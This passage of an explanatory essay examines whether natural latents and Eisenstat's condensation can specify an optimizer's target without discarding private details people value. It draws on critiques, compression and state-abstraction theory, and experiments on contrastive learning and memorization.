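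- The same condensation yields a latent with full redundancy if nearly everything that members of the group share is in folders that mention the whole group.

A single condensation therefore contains many natural latents, one for each group of parts. It could handle the woman's memories by assigning each memory to the moments when she has it.

### What two minds must agree on

The main attraction of natural latents is the guarantee that two minds share them, and condensation has a similar guarantee. If two people each have a perfect condensation of the same parts, then for any label, the contents of the label's folder and all the folders above it in one condensation determine the contents of the corresponding folders in the other. The folder whose label lists every part has no folders above it, so the two people must have the same contents in that folder. When these contents are a natural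 latent, this is the agreement theorem for natural latents.

The guarantee is also useful for labels that cover more than one picture but not all of them. Suppose a third picture has the same green lines and 20 bits of its own purple, and the first two pictures also share 5 bits of blue lines. Under full redundancy, the three pictures have no natural latent, because the third doesn't show the blue lines, and a latent without them would leave out something the first two share. A perfect condensation puts the green lines in {1, 2, 3} and the blue lines in {1, 2}, and any two people with perfect condensations must agree about the green and blue lines taken together.

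Some of what people value is like the blue lines, including the shared history that Grau thinks makes a loved one irreplaceable. If the parts are 1,000 people and two of them remember their friendship well, the shared memories get a latent that covers just those two. So the reply is most convincing for detail that a few parts share.

The reply is much less convincing for private detail. For the label {1}, the theorem covers every folder whose label includes part 1. By the basic rule, these folders determine part 1, and in a perfect condensation, part 1 also determines them, so they contain the same information as part 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that two people agree about part 1, which is already one of its assumptions.

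Alice and Bob can have different things in the folder {1}. Suppose Alice files the number of the purple pattern, from 0 to 1,048,575. Bob adds the number of the green pattern to Alice's number and files the result, starting again from zero if the sum passes 1,048,575. Both condensations are perfect, since anyone with the green lines can convert one number into the other. But someone who sees only Bob's number still has 10 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Bob's folder contains a mixture of purple and green, a concept Alice has no use for, and the score doesn't penalize it.

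The agreement theorem also has an approximate version, which allows some information to leak into neighbouring folders, but how far it applies is an open question. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) looks for conditions loose enough that interesting data meets them but strict enough to make the latents approximately unique. One candidate, almost perfect condensation, no longer requires every single part to reveal the contents of the folders that mention it. A group of parts has to reveal a folder's contents only if it includes more than some fixed number of the parts on that folder's label.

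The example there is a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two rolls of different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. One sum reveals little about either die's bias, but many sums together reveal a lot. Each bias gets a folder, and so does the idiosyncratic information in each observation. The label on an idiosyncratic folder lists only one part, and the relaxed condition covers only labels that list more parts than the fixed number. If that number is 1 or higher, the condition doesn't apply to these folders. Relaxing the condition makes the theory apply more widely, but it also weakens what the theory requires of private detail.

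*Research directions in condensation* also considers a scene with a tree. One latent might give the tree's rough position and orientation, and smaller ones the shapes of its branches. If the branches are much smaller than the tree, the two kinds of latent are easy to separate. If they aren't, one has to see the branches to know the tree's rough shape, and it is hard to say which latent the information belongs to.

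A random walk shows what agreement may look like in such cases. Someone starts at zero and takes 16 steps, each equally likely to be forwards or backwards. Alice summarizes the walk by its position after step 8 and then fills in each half. Bob divides the walk at steps 7 and 9. The position after step 8 has about 2.5 bits of entropy. Knowing the position after step 7 leaves one bit of uncertainty about it, and knowing the positions after steps 7 and 9 leaves half a bit. So a few of Bob's latents nearly determine one of Alice's, but no single latent of his corresponds to it. *Research directions in condensation* asks whether stronger agreement is possible. A few-to-one translation might be good enough to protect what somebody values, as long as whoever builds the optimizer knows which few latents to use.

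### Keeping a detail and knowing that it matters

Suppose the parts are readings from different instruments on a hospital ward, and only one scanner picks up a patient's response to a command. Under condensation, that response goes into the scanner's own latent, along with the scanner's electrical noise and the patient's slight movements on the table. The theory treats all three alike because none of them appears in any other reading. Similarly, in a box of gas, each region's own latent contains the positions of its molecules.

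Together, the folders contain no more information than the parts did. A designer with access to the parts could always have written a target in terms of them, without any theory of concepts. The difficulty was deciding which of the 50 bits in the pictures, or of the far larger number in a brain, an optimizer must preserve. Condensation separates 10 of those bits from the other 40 and shows which 20 of the 40 belong to each picture, but it doesn't distinguish one purple line from another.

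Finer parts would help somewhat. If the designer divides the first picture into 100 squares, a purple line that crosses several of them gets a folder that lists those squares, while a speck of dust stays in a folder for one square. That singles out the line as an object, much as the moving pieces of the chair single out the chair. But the line's folder still doesn't show that the owner loves this line and would happily lose the one next to it. Someone could sort the details by how much they matter, but that would be a different reply, because values would then decide what to keep.

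The number of folders is also a practical problem. Eisenstat's theory defines a good condensation but doesn't give an algorithm for finding one, and with 1,000 people as the parts, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible labels.

Facts that depend on several parts at once raise a different problem. Whether the purple lines on the two sheets would cross, for example, depends on both sheets. Anyone who opens all the folders can compute the answer, but no folder contains it, and the score penalizes adding it. Suppose someone who has seen only one picture thinks a crossing is as likely as not. If the shared folder also records whether the lines cross, a reader who wants only the first picture has to fetch 31 bits instead of 30. Filing the answer under one picture doesn't help, because a reader who wants that picture still fetches the extra bit.

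Condensation retains everything needed to work out the XOR of two coin flips but has no latent for it. The same is true of the imaginary person whose mood depends on whether an odd number of three brain regions is active. There are 256 possible rules for sorting the eight patterns of activity into "content" and "miserable". Condensation gives each region a latent but offers no reason to pick the right rule. If a mood like this matters, the designer has to discover the rule some other way and can then write a target that uses it.

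### Why no single atom reveals a dog

Ordinary concepts can have the same problem. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 post asks how the theory handles synergistic information, such as the fact that a collection of atoms is a dog. Larger chunks of the collection would show that it is a dog, but the commenter doubts that using larger chunks always helps. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, the position of one appendage might be consistent with both extracting resources and travelling quickly, and perhaps no small piece of the machine shows what the whole is doing.

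Treating successive moments as the parts would work here, since a complete picture of the animal at any moment shows that it is a dog. The commenter finds this unambitious because many concepts seem to be about how the pieces of a thing fit together at a single moment, and a theory of concepts should explain those too.

Wentworth agrees that this is an open problem and calls it "an active topic for us right now". He thinks full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts, because nobody can recognize a dog from one atom. In his view weak redundancy is too weak, since one can remove far more than a single atom and still recognize the dog. He would like a condition in between, such as being able to recognize the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms, and a proof that under that condition the atoms have a suitably simple structure given the latent.

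The obvious version of this reply fails because a secret can be spread over many parts so that any 2% of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. Wentworth says that such tricks require each part to have enormous entropy, so a reasonable limit on the size of the parts might rule them out. That seems too optimistic, because a standard method from cryptography needs only modest parts. To hide a number among 1,000 parts, the method uses a random polynomial of degree at most 19, modulo the prime 1,009, with the number as its constant term. Each part records the polynomial's value at a different non-zero point. Any 20 parts determine the polynomial and so the secret, any 19 leave every secret equally likely, and each part has only about 10 bits. A size limit would have to be tight to exclude this method, although it is hard to see why anything in a dog would be arranged in such a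 way.

The commenter proposes a hierarchy in which molecules are abstractions over atoms, larger structures are abstractions over molecules, and so on up to the dog, but admits that this doesn't quite work yet. Another discussion of the post applies a similar idea to trees. Firs share features with each other that acacias lack, so no natural latent covers all trees. One can find a latent for firs and another for acacias, then look for what the two latents share. Condensation would express this with one folder for all the trees, one for the firs and one for the acacias.

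Another suggestion is to define redundancy over a chosen collection of subsets of the parts, which may overlap. A latent might be readable from X₁ and X₂ together, and from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ alone. Weak redundancy is the special case in which each subset leaves out exactly one part. With a suitable collection, the latent could include facts that no single atom or brain region reveals. But it would then depend on the choice of subsets as well as parts, and there are far more ways to choose subsets.

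### Two particles and the choice of variables

Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the approach depends too heavily on which variables one starts with. They imagine two particles on a line whose positions are either both positive or both negative. If the variables are the two positions, they share information, because either one is enough to tell which side both particles are on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, and in those variables the redundant information disappears.

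Suppose, for example, that both particles are near +10 or both are near −10, with equal probability, and that each strays from there by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The natural latent over the two positions is the side they are on, which is one bit. The centre of mass also reveals the side. The difference between the positions doesn't, because the +10 or −10 cancels out, and it is independent of the centre of mass. The natural latent over the centre of mass and the difference is therefore empty. The side is now private detail of the centre of mass, although the particles haven't changed.

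Condensation keeps the bit that records the side whichever parts we choose. The bit goes in the shared folder when the parts are positions, and in the folder for the centre of mass alone when they are the new variables. The agreement theorem doesn't connect the two arrangements because it assumes that both people start from the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell make the same assumption for natural latents. They usually picture the parts as separated in time or space, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

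Wentworth answers the objection by arguing that the universe strongly favours some ways of dividing it. Physical influences are local, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of space that are far apart. An agent's senses don't normally deliver such mixtures either. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but that doesn't matter, since relabelling a patch's contents doesn't change what information it shares with the others.

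One of the three critics is not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable even though it involves all the particles at once. A long series of overlapping local changes can also add up to a change that involves distant variables, so it isn't clear which changes to allow.

Wentworth's reply works well for gears and gases, where most choices of well-separated chunks give the same latent. It helps less when somebody's values are at stake, because locality doesn't determine how large the parts should be or how long they should last. A single dog, a batch of 1,000 dogs and one week of a particular dog's life are all local enough to serve as parts. The latent over batches contains the general properties of dogs, while the latent over the weeks of one dog's life contains that dog's temperament and the scar on its ear.

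## The view that values must decide which details to keep

The theory of natural latents doesn't determine whether a designer should give an optimizer the latent over batches of dogs or the latent over the weeks of one dog's life. Some critics think only people's values can settle this. On their view, no summary is right for every purpose, so one has to first ask what matters and then keep whatever information that requires. If they are right, the target would no longer be a function of the natural latent, and premise 1 of the objection would be false.

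A commenter on the post that introduced Wentworth's research project argues for this view by analogy with data compression. The best lossless compression of some data is the same whatever anyone values, but the best lossy compression depends on a utility function, which measures how much someone values each outcome. The commenter conjectures that values matter most when a summary is still too big for a mind to handle, because the mind then has to drop some of it.

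### What to drop from a picture

Lossless compression shortens a file so that a computer can still rebuild the original exactly. It gives short codes to common contents and long codes to rare ones, and the average code length can't be less than the entropy of the contents. The best code depends only on how probable the contents are, so two people with opposite tastes would choose the same one.

Lossy compression permanently discards some information. In an example from Princeton University's AI blog, a photo on a phone takes up about 3 megabytes, but a file that listed the colour of every pixel would take up about 25. Part of the reduction comes from discarding detail that people hardly notice.

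A lossy method needs a distortion function d(x, z), which specifies how bad it is to have the summary z in place of the original x. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, give the standard formula for the fewest bits that keep the average distortion down to some level D:

R(D) = min I(X; Z) over all summaries Z with E[d(X, Z)] ≤ D.

The problem has no answer until somebody chooses d. Suppose there is room for only 10 of the 30 bits in the artist's first picture. Someone who cares only about the green lines should keep those and loses nothing they care about, while someone who cares only about the purple lines should drop the green and keep half the purple. The natural latent is the right choice for someone who uses one picture only to predict the other.

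| What somebody cares about | Smallest summary that is enough | Is the natural latent enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The green lines | The 10 green bits | Yes |
| Whether the first picture still has its original purple lines | One yes-or-no answer | No |
| Whether the purple lines on the two sheets cross | One yes-or-no answer | No |
| Every line on both sheets | All 50 bits | No |

Only the full 50 bits would suit everyone in the table. Arumugam and Van Roy report a similar theorem from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. For a given set of policies and ways of valuing states, a simplified model of the agent's surroundings counts as equivalent to the true one if it always leads to the same calculations of value. If the set includes every policy and every way of valuing states, the only equivalent model is the true one, so a designer can simplify only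 by deciding that some policies or ways of valuing states don't matter.

*Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* describes compressors that keep the information needed for any task whose answer stays the same when the data is changed in certain chosen ways. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one of these compressors uses about a thousandth of the bits that JPEG does. Many purposes can share one small summary, but someone still has to choose the changes. If they included redrawing the purple lines, the summary would not preserve the original lines for anyone who wanted them.

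### Information that is useful for many goals

Wentworth's early account defined abstraction relative to a purpose. In *What is Abstraction?* (2019), he describes an abstract model as one that throws away information but can still answer some set of questions, as a street map shows distances but not potholes. He noticed that this definition was too permissive, because anything is a map of anything else if one picks only the questions it happens to answer. He suggested that natural abstractions answer large sets of questions that all need roughly the same information.

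A commenter there argues that lossy compression "depends on what you want" and illustrates this with an odd, invented goal. Two friends want as many DNA strings as possible to have a prime MD5 hash. MD5 is a procedure that scrambles any file into a 128-bit number. The friends call such strings "ana". Roughly one string in 90 is ana, and changing a single letter can change whether a string qualifies. The friends need the word for their goal, though it is useless to nearly everyone else.

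Wentworth calls the argument that values must decide which details to keep "technically true, but less important than it seems at first glance". Writing DNA as a string of four letters helps with a very wide range of goals, while the hash helps with very few. He adds that lossy methods can often reuse the patterns that a lossless method finds.

This is a good reason to expect different minds to share many concepts. But the four-letter string is an easy case, because it contains the whole sequence, so the friends can use it to compute whether the string is ana. A natural latent over a thousand people's DNA keeps only what they all share, which isn't enough to compute the hash of any one person's DNA. Information can be useful for almost every goal and still leave out what a particular goal is about.

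### Two players on one grid

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share abstractions mostly because they have similar senses, goals, surroundings and memory limits. To isolate the effect of goals, the post describes a game in which a player moves a cursor around a 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels and flips their colours. Player A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. Player B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black one in the 4 × 4 middle.

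With plenty of memory, either player could list what to do at each pixel. If their programs have to be short, A's will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B's "middle" and "rim". The players perceive the same grid in the same way but still end up with different concepts.

The two players want the same colour for 18 of the pixels and opposite colours for the other 18, so their goals are about as unrelated as two goals can be. A grid that is perfect for A scores 18 out of 36 for B, which is the average score of a random grid. The game starts from a random grid. If each pixel's colour is independent of the rest, the natural latent over the pixels is empty, so it contains neither player's score.

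The post discusses adding all these similarities to the hypothesis as conditions, but the hypothesis would then claim little more than that identical minds have identical concepts. It favors researcher Alex Altair's suggestion that a small change in goals changes a mind's concepts only slightly, and that a large change in concepts requires enormously different goals. Nobody in the discussion knew of any work that had made this suggestion precise.

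Wentworth replies that natural abstractions must not depend on agents having similar goals, and that a lack of convergence between agents with different goals would be strong evidence against his hypothesis. However, he expects convergence only among agents with fairly general abilities. Humans can't see infrared light, but it became a useful concept as their abilities grew. Another commenter points out that if both players used the same board, A would need the concepts "middle" and "rim" to predict B's moves.

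These replies weaken the case against shared concepts, but they are less helpful to a designer who wants to use those concepts as a target. In the same discussion, the post's author asks whether even an agent that valued one atom being in an exact position would use natural abstractions, because they are the practical way to get things done. Wentworth agrees, and adds that the alternatives would take vastly more computation or data. But this agent would then be using natural abstractions to pursue a goal that they leave out as a detail.

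### Pressure and the position of one particle

Soto (2024) raises a similar case in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a conversation with Wentworth. Pressure is a useful summary of a gas for people who care about large-scale patterns, but it doesn't seem useful to someone who cares where one particle is.

Wentworth answers that such a person loses nothing by keeping only the pressure, volume and temperature. Because of chaos, nobody can predict the particle's later position better than these three allow without extraordinarily precise initial measurements. Soto concludes that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can measure, and Wentworth agrees. Soto also suggests that capable agents might end up with similar concepts anyway, because they can build instruments such as thermal cameras to detect what their senses miss.

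The argument from chaos works for thermal jitter, but not for the details of a statue or a person's memories, which can last for decades. These details are predictable, but a natural latent over many statues or many people drops them because each is recorded in only one place.

Wentworth also argues that some goals reward an agent for tracking many abstractions, as in a game whose players don't learn how to win until late. He expects an advanced AI to already track the most general properties of humans, "as opposed to properties of specific humans", which are more local. It could learn about specific humans if its target required that, which is what premise 4 is about.

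In a later discussion, a defender of natural abstractions argues that the world itself favours concepts with a wide reach. Soto replies that this is circular, since one must already have decided which effects count. Counting every conceivable effect wouldn't help either, because every division of a system's states into two groups would score the same. If a system has eight possible states, there are 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no questions about it, and any summary that divides the states into two groups settles exactly four of them: whether the state is in the first group, whether it is in the second, and the two questions whose answer is always the same.

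So "useful for many purposes" has to mean useful for many purposes of a particular kind. One reasonable candidate, drawn from physics, is purposes that involve distant parts of the world. Pressure is much more useful for those purposes than an arbitrary division is, but a person's attachment to one local thing is not a purpose of that kind.

In *An Ontology of Representations*, Stakenborg (2026) takes observer-dependence further. Even with a gas, a physicist has to decide how finely to divide the possible states before counting them, so the entropy isn't uniquely defined. (This choice matters less than which large-scale variables to track, because a finer division typically adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves the differences unchanged.) Stakenborg also argues that current AI models share concepts because they learn from human photographs and text by similar methods. Their agreement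 is real and useful, but it comes from how people train them and could change.

A commenter who thinks both camps are partly wrong replies with experiments on texts. A system that could memorize its texts reached 97% accuracy in training but learned nothing that transferred. The same design, given too many texts to memorize, reached only 42.75% but formed concepts that also fitted novels it had never seen. When the commenter shuffled the order of events, the signal fell by 95%, which suggests that the system had learned real temporal structure. The results support the idea that what a system keeps depends on how hard it has to compress, but they don't test whether different goals would change what it keeps.

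### When grouping situations loses nothing

Reinforcement learning has a precise version of the question of which details to keep. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each and receives a reward, here between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ (gamma). If γ is 0.9, the highest total discounted reward an agent can get is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A state abstraction sorts the states into groups, and an agent that plans with it must treat all the states in a group alike.

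Li, Walsh and Littman worked out in 2006 which groupings of states are safe, and they summarize the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The best plan for the groups is also the best plan for the original problem if the states within each group have the same rewards and transitions. A weaker condition is enough, which is that the states in each group share a best action and that action is worth the same amount in each state.

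An agent can lose reward by grouping states together just because they share the same best action. Suppose it must enter one of two rooms, and the best action in each is to press a button. The button gives a reward of 0.9 in one room and 0.1 in the other, but entering the worse room gives an extra 0.1. An agent that groups the rooms together values them equally, so it chooses the worse room for the extra reward. Ignoring discounting, it gets a total of 0.2 instead of 0.9.

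Exact matches are rare, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow some variation. Take the total reward that an agent can expect if it chooses a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. If, for every action, this total varies by at most ε within a group, then planning with the groups loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

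The bound comes from errors that build up. Grouping can make the agent's estimate of each action's value wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ). When the agent compares two actions, one estimate may be too high and the other too low, which doubles the possible loss. The agent may then repeat the mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent may lose up to 2 out of a maximum of 10. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 20, which is uninformative because the agent can't lose more than 10. Actual losses may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case.

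An exact natural latent also sorts states into groups, one for each value of the latent. Its own ε measures error in bits and can be zero even when value varies enormously within a group. Suppose the owner of the first picture gets a reward of 1 for every step that the original purple lines survive, and 0.01 each time somebody repaints them. Leaving the picture alone earns a total of 10. But an agent that groups all pictures with the same green lines, and weights them equally, calculates that leaving the picture alone gives an average reward of about one millionth per step, because only one purple pattern in 1,048,576 is the original. It therefore repaints at every step and earns a total of about 0.1.

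A natural latent is safe to plan with if all the worlds it groups together are about equally good. Mediation and redundancy don't ensure this, because neither condition refers to value.

### What it costs to start from values

A designer could choose groups that fit the owner's values instead. The summary would then be a yes-or-no answer to whether the original purple lines survive. But a stranger who has never seen the picture may have no concept that determines the answer, so the designer would no longer be guaranteed that other minds share the summary.

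The designer also has to know the values already. Abel and colleagues observe that finding exact groups often requires working out the best behaviour first, which defeats the purpose of grouping. Walsh and colleagues consider this a heavy requirement and accept it only because an agent can reuse the groups on later problems. Grouping states by their rewards and transitions doesn't require a full solution, but it still requires the rewards and gives a far weaker guarantee. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, the bound of Abel and colleagues is informative only if ε is below about six millionths. Having to know the values first is an even bigger problem in AI alignment, because natural abstractions appeal to people largely as a way around the difficulty of writing down their values.

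An agent doesn't need to start with the right groups. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) divides an agent's error into a part due to unfinished learning and a part due to the grouping. The agent begins with coarse groups and refines them once the learning error is as small as the grouping error. In small test problems, this gave nearly optimal results with much less information. However, the measure of grouping error uses the rewards, so if no reward depends on a patient's silent pain, the agent never has a reason to separate patients who are in pain from those who aren't.

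Values can also be mistaken, or rest on mistaken beliefs, which is an argument for keeping more detail than anyone's current values require. For example, a hospital that designed its records around the 1994 view that vegetative patients can't feel pain would have had no reason to record possible signs of pain, and clinicians who later changed their minds couldn't have recovered that information.

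### Shared concepts as a vocabulary

Defenders of natural abstractions can accept much of this and still hold that shared concepts come first. Wentworth's slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, present abstraction as a good model for the foundations of language. On this view, natural abstractions supply the words that people then use to state what they value. For example, "Keep the tree in my garden" consists of common words, although a latent over trees contains nothing about that particular tree.

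Ordinary words can be very specific when combined. It takes 33 yes-or-no answers to single out one of eight billion people, and 20 to single out one of the purple patterns. If the questions use only concepts that the owner and a machine both understand, such as "line" and "left of", the owner can describe the original pattern to the machine even if it has never seen it.

In his reply to the commenter who raised lossy compression, Wentworth says he thinks natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, so two people can't have intuitive notions of snow that are different but arbitrarily close. If so, a rough indication is enough to pick out the right concept. He also notes that people can refer to something without knowing its content. They can discuss the DNA that trees have in common without having read the sequence, and the discovery that wood consists of cells didn't change what "wood"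 referred to. In the same way, "my missing friend's happiness" refers to something the speaker doesn't know.

This is the best answer to the argument from compression, because it gives up premise 1 and so lets a target refer to a detail that neither the summary nor the speaker's mind contains. To keep the tree in the garden, an optimizer has to look at that tree, and its target isn't a function of the latent over trees. Defenders and critics are then fairly close, since both can accept that shared concepts determine what words mean and that people's values determine what to say with them.

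People who hold this view can still disagree about how much of what people value can be put into words. A general statement such as "No patient should be in pain" covers every patient in the world, including those who can't respond, without listing them. It is much harder to state what one person sees in another. An instruction to preserve trees won't save the initials a couple carved into one unless the couple mention the carving or a broader instruction, such as to leave treasured things alone, covers it.

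## Whether trained models lose non-redundant detail

An instruction to leave treasured things alone can protect a carving only if the machine following it has some record of the carving. The theory of natural latents doesn't settle whether machines keep such records, because it describes an ideal summary, and a trained neural network may contain more or less than that. Machine learning researchers often train networks to capture what several sources of data have in common, and they run into a closely related problem when a later task depends on something only one source contained.

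### Training on what two views share

Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph or a photograph and its caption. The network turns each view into a list of numbers called a representation. Training rewards representations that are similar within a pair and different between pairs, so it rewards keeping information that helps match the two views but not keeping anything else.

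Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, worked out what this could cost. They call a representation of one view sufficient if it contains everything that view reveals about the other, and minimal if it contains as little else as possible. For the two pictures with the same green lines, the minimal sufficient representation is the green lines, which are also the natural latent. Let v₁ and v₂ be the views, z the minimal sufficient representation of v₁, and T the information that some later task requires. Then

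I(v₁; T) = I(z; T) + I(v₁; T | v₂).

The last term, the loss, is the information about the task that the first view adds to the second. The loss is all 20 bits if the task is to name the purple pattern on the first sheet, and zero if the task concerns only the green lines.

Real training only approximates this ideal, so Wang and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The views were two copies of each photograph, randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its representations for various tasks. For comparison, they trained other networks that also had to reconstruct their input, which requires keeping some detail that the views don't share.

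On CIFAR-10 itself, accuracy was 85.8% with or without the extra requirement. But the requirement raised accuracy at identifying flowers from 42.8% to 54.2%, and at identifying traffic signs from 92.4% to 95.8%. The recolouring probably explains the poor result on flowers, since it makes colour unreliable for matching two views, and flowers can often be told apart by colour. Longer training also lowered the average accuracy on the other datasets, as expected if the networks were gradually losing unshared detail.

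The gains are only a rough measure of how much detail was lost, because reconstruction may help in other ways. They were also much smaller for a larger network trained on ImageNet, where accuracy on flowers rose only from 93.5% to 94.5%. That network had more capacity and more varied training photographs, and it isn't clear which preserved the detail. The problem also occurs outside contrastive learning. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with human labels scored 46.1% on flowers, and 53.2% when Wang and colleagues made it retain more of its input.

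### A texture that only one picture has

Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024) designed a cleaner test in *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The two images in a pair always have the same shape, but their textures and colours vary independently. Shape is therefore the natural latent over the pair, and texture is private detail like the purple lines.

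In another experiment, the task was to tell whether the texture of one image and the colour of the other obeyed an arbitrary rule, such as that stripes go with red. This information is synergistic, because neither image is enough on its own. *InfMasking* (2025) lists the exact scores for several methods, including a new one of the same name:

| Method | Shape (shared) | Texture (private) | Rule (needs both images) |
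|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Contrastive learning between the images | 100.0% | 11.6% | 50.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | 99.8% | 82.4% | 50.1% |
| CoMM | 99.9% | 86.8% | 71.4% |
| InfMasking | 99.9% | 90.6% | 77.0% |

A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of its input. Dufumier and colleagues' method, CoMM, merges two images into one representation and trains that representation to stay similar when both images are altered. InfMasking adds training that hides most of each image's features before merging them.

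The 11.6% for texture is close to a total loss. The 50.0% for the rule is weaker evidence of loss, because a linear classifier may be unable to detect whether two features match even when the representation contains both. When Dufumier and colleagues merged the images using only linear layers, the classifier still identified textures about 81% of the time but scored exactly 50% on the rule.

The masked autoencoder result is the most relevant to general models. Its training didn't specify that texture would be useful, but it kept most of the information about texture because texture helps to fill in the hidden parts of the input. Language models also learn by predicting parts of their input, so one might expect them to keep a good deal of private detail for the same reason.

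Even contrastive learning doesn't always lose so much. In *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data from shared and private factors and estimated how many bits about each survived. A standard contrastive representation kept about 12.6 bits of shared information and 4.5 bits of private information. Their method, FactorCL, learns separate representations for the two kinds. It kept up to 7.8 bits of private information but only about 10 bits of shared information.

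*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a recent survey by Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), helps to explain the partial loss. It describes a proof by Almudévar and colleagues that the usual contrastive objective does not force a network to remove unshared information. The detail tends to disappear because nothing rewards keeping it. Premise 4 of the objection describes the same lack of incentive in an optimizer, though there it affects what happens to the world rather than what a network learns.

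### Sarcasm, jokes and film genres

In more realistic tasks, the two views are different media. A sarcastic remark on television may be obvious from the speaker's tone or face but not from the words. Dufumier and colleagues compared three methods that learn without labels, again by training a linear classifier on the results:

| Task | Standard contrastive learning | FactorCL | CoMM |
|---|---|---|---|
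| Detecting sarcasm in television clips | 53.5% | 55.8% | 63.9% |
| Detecting humour in recorded talks | 50.1% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| Judging sentiment in online videos | 47.8% | 51.2% | 67.5% |
| Predicting outcomes from patient records | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.4% |

Standard contrastive learning did no better than chance on humour. CoMM's gains on humour, sarcasm and sentiment are large, but some may come from its more powerful way of combining the media rather than from keeping detail that the other methods lost.

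A further comparison by Liang and colleagues suggests that private detail matters more in the patient records than it first appears to. When both methods could use the correct answers during training, standard contrastive learning scored 67.4% on these records and FactorCL 76.8%. On sarcasm, the corresponding scores were 52.8% and 69.9%, a gain of 17 points, compared with about 2 points when neither method had the answers. So it seems much easier to keep the right private detail when one already knows what it will be used for, which fits the view that values must determine which details a summary keeps.

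Dufumier and colleagues also tried to predict a film's genre from its poster and plot description. They started with CLIP, a network that had already learned to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP scored 58.9 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed genres against false ones. Further contrastive training on posters and plots lowered the score to 54.5, while CoMM, starting from the same network, raised it to 61.5. Dufumier and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't benefit from learning redundant information. The scores are suggestive evidence for this, but further training on a small dataset can also damage a general network for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

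Learning from shared information works well when the task depends on it. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reports that, on artificial datasets consisting mostly of shared information, accuracy rose steadily and then levelled off as the representations of two media were made to match more closely. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves that, in a simple linear setting, matching loses information found in only one medium when the media reveal different things about the task, but it doesn't estimate how much is lost.

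### Examples that occur only once

Rare cases can also be private detail if the parts are the examples in a training set. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman counts an example as memorized if the trained model labels it correctly but probably wouldn't have if trained without it. A weakly redundant latent over the training examples would omit most of what a model has memorized in this sense, because such a latent can't depend on any single example.

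Feldman argues that accurate models may need to memorize, because their main difficulty is often a lack of data on rare and atypical cases. Suppose that one mushroom in ten belongs to a species that appears only once in the training data and looks like no other, and that half of these species are poisonous. A classifier that kept nothing from single examples could only guess whether these mushrooms were poisonous, so it would misjudge 5% of all mushrooms, however well it did on the common species.

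*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that near-optimal accuracy on such data requires memorizing examples that are the only members of their group. The survey cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples also help models handle new combinations of features. It also mentions exact memorization by language models and the worry that models memorize sensitive data. Such memorization is a privacy concern, but it is mildly reassuring here because a model that has memorized one person's details has at least not reduced that person to a general pattern.

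However, Feldman's argument supports keeping a rare example only if it helps with future cases. The poisonous mushroom is worth keeping because somebody may pick another one, whereas the initials on one tree help predict very little about anything else.

Compressing a trained network may remove detail that it had learned. To find the affected cases, Hooker and colleagues compare a group of ordinary networks with a group of pruned ones, which have fewer connections, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They flag every image for which the two groups' most common answers differ. The method ignores the true label, so the pruned networks aren't necessarily wrong about a flagged image. Overall accuracy can hide these changes, since it stays the same if pruning spoils 50 answers out of 10,000 and corrects another 50.

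### Whether large models converge on what is shared

Another line of research might suggest that large models keep mainly what is common to all media. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. If a large vision model places two photographs close together, a large language model will tend to place their captions close together too. They hypothesize that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

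Some information appears in only one medium. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) studies this imbalance in networks like CLIP. A caption typically leaves out much of what its image shows, and nothing in the image indicates which parts the caption will mention. Two models could therefore become more alike either by learning more about what the media share or by dropping what they don't.

*Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) varies how much information appears in only one medium. When the media were perfectly redundant, the results supported the hypothesis. As unique information increased, the models became less similar, and more similar models often no longer performed better. If the models had been converging by dropping unique detail, adding more of it should have made little difference. The result therefore fits better with models that keep some of their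 own medium's detail, although the extra detail may also have made the shared information harder to learn.

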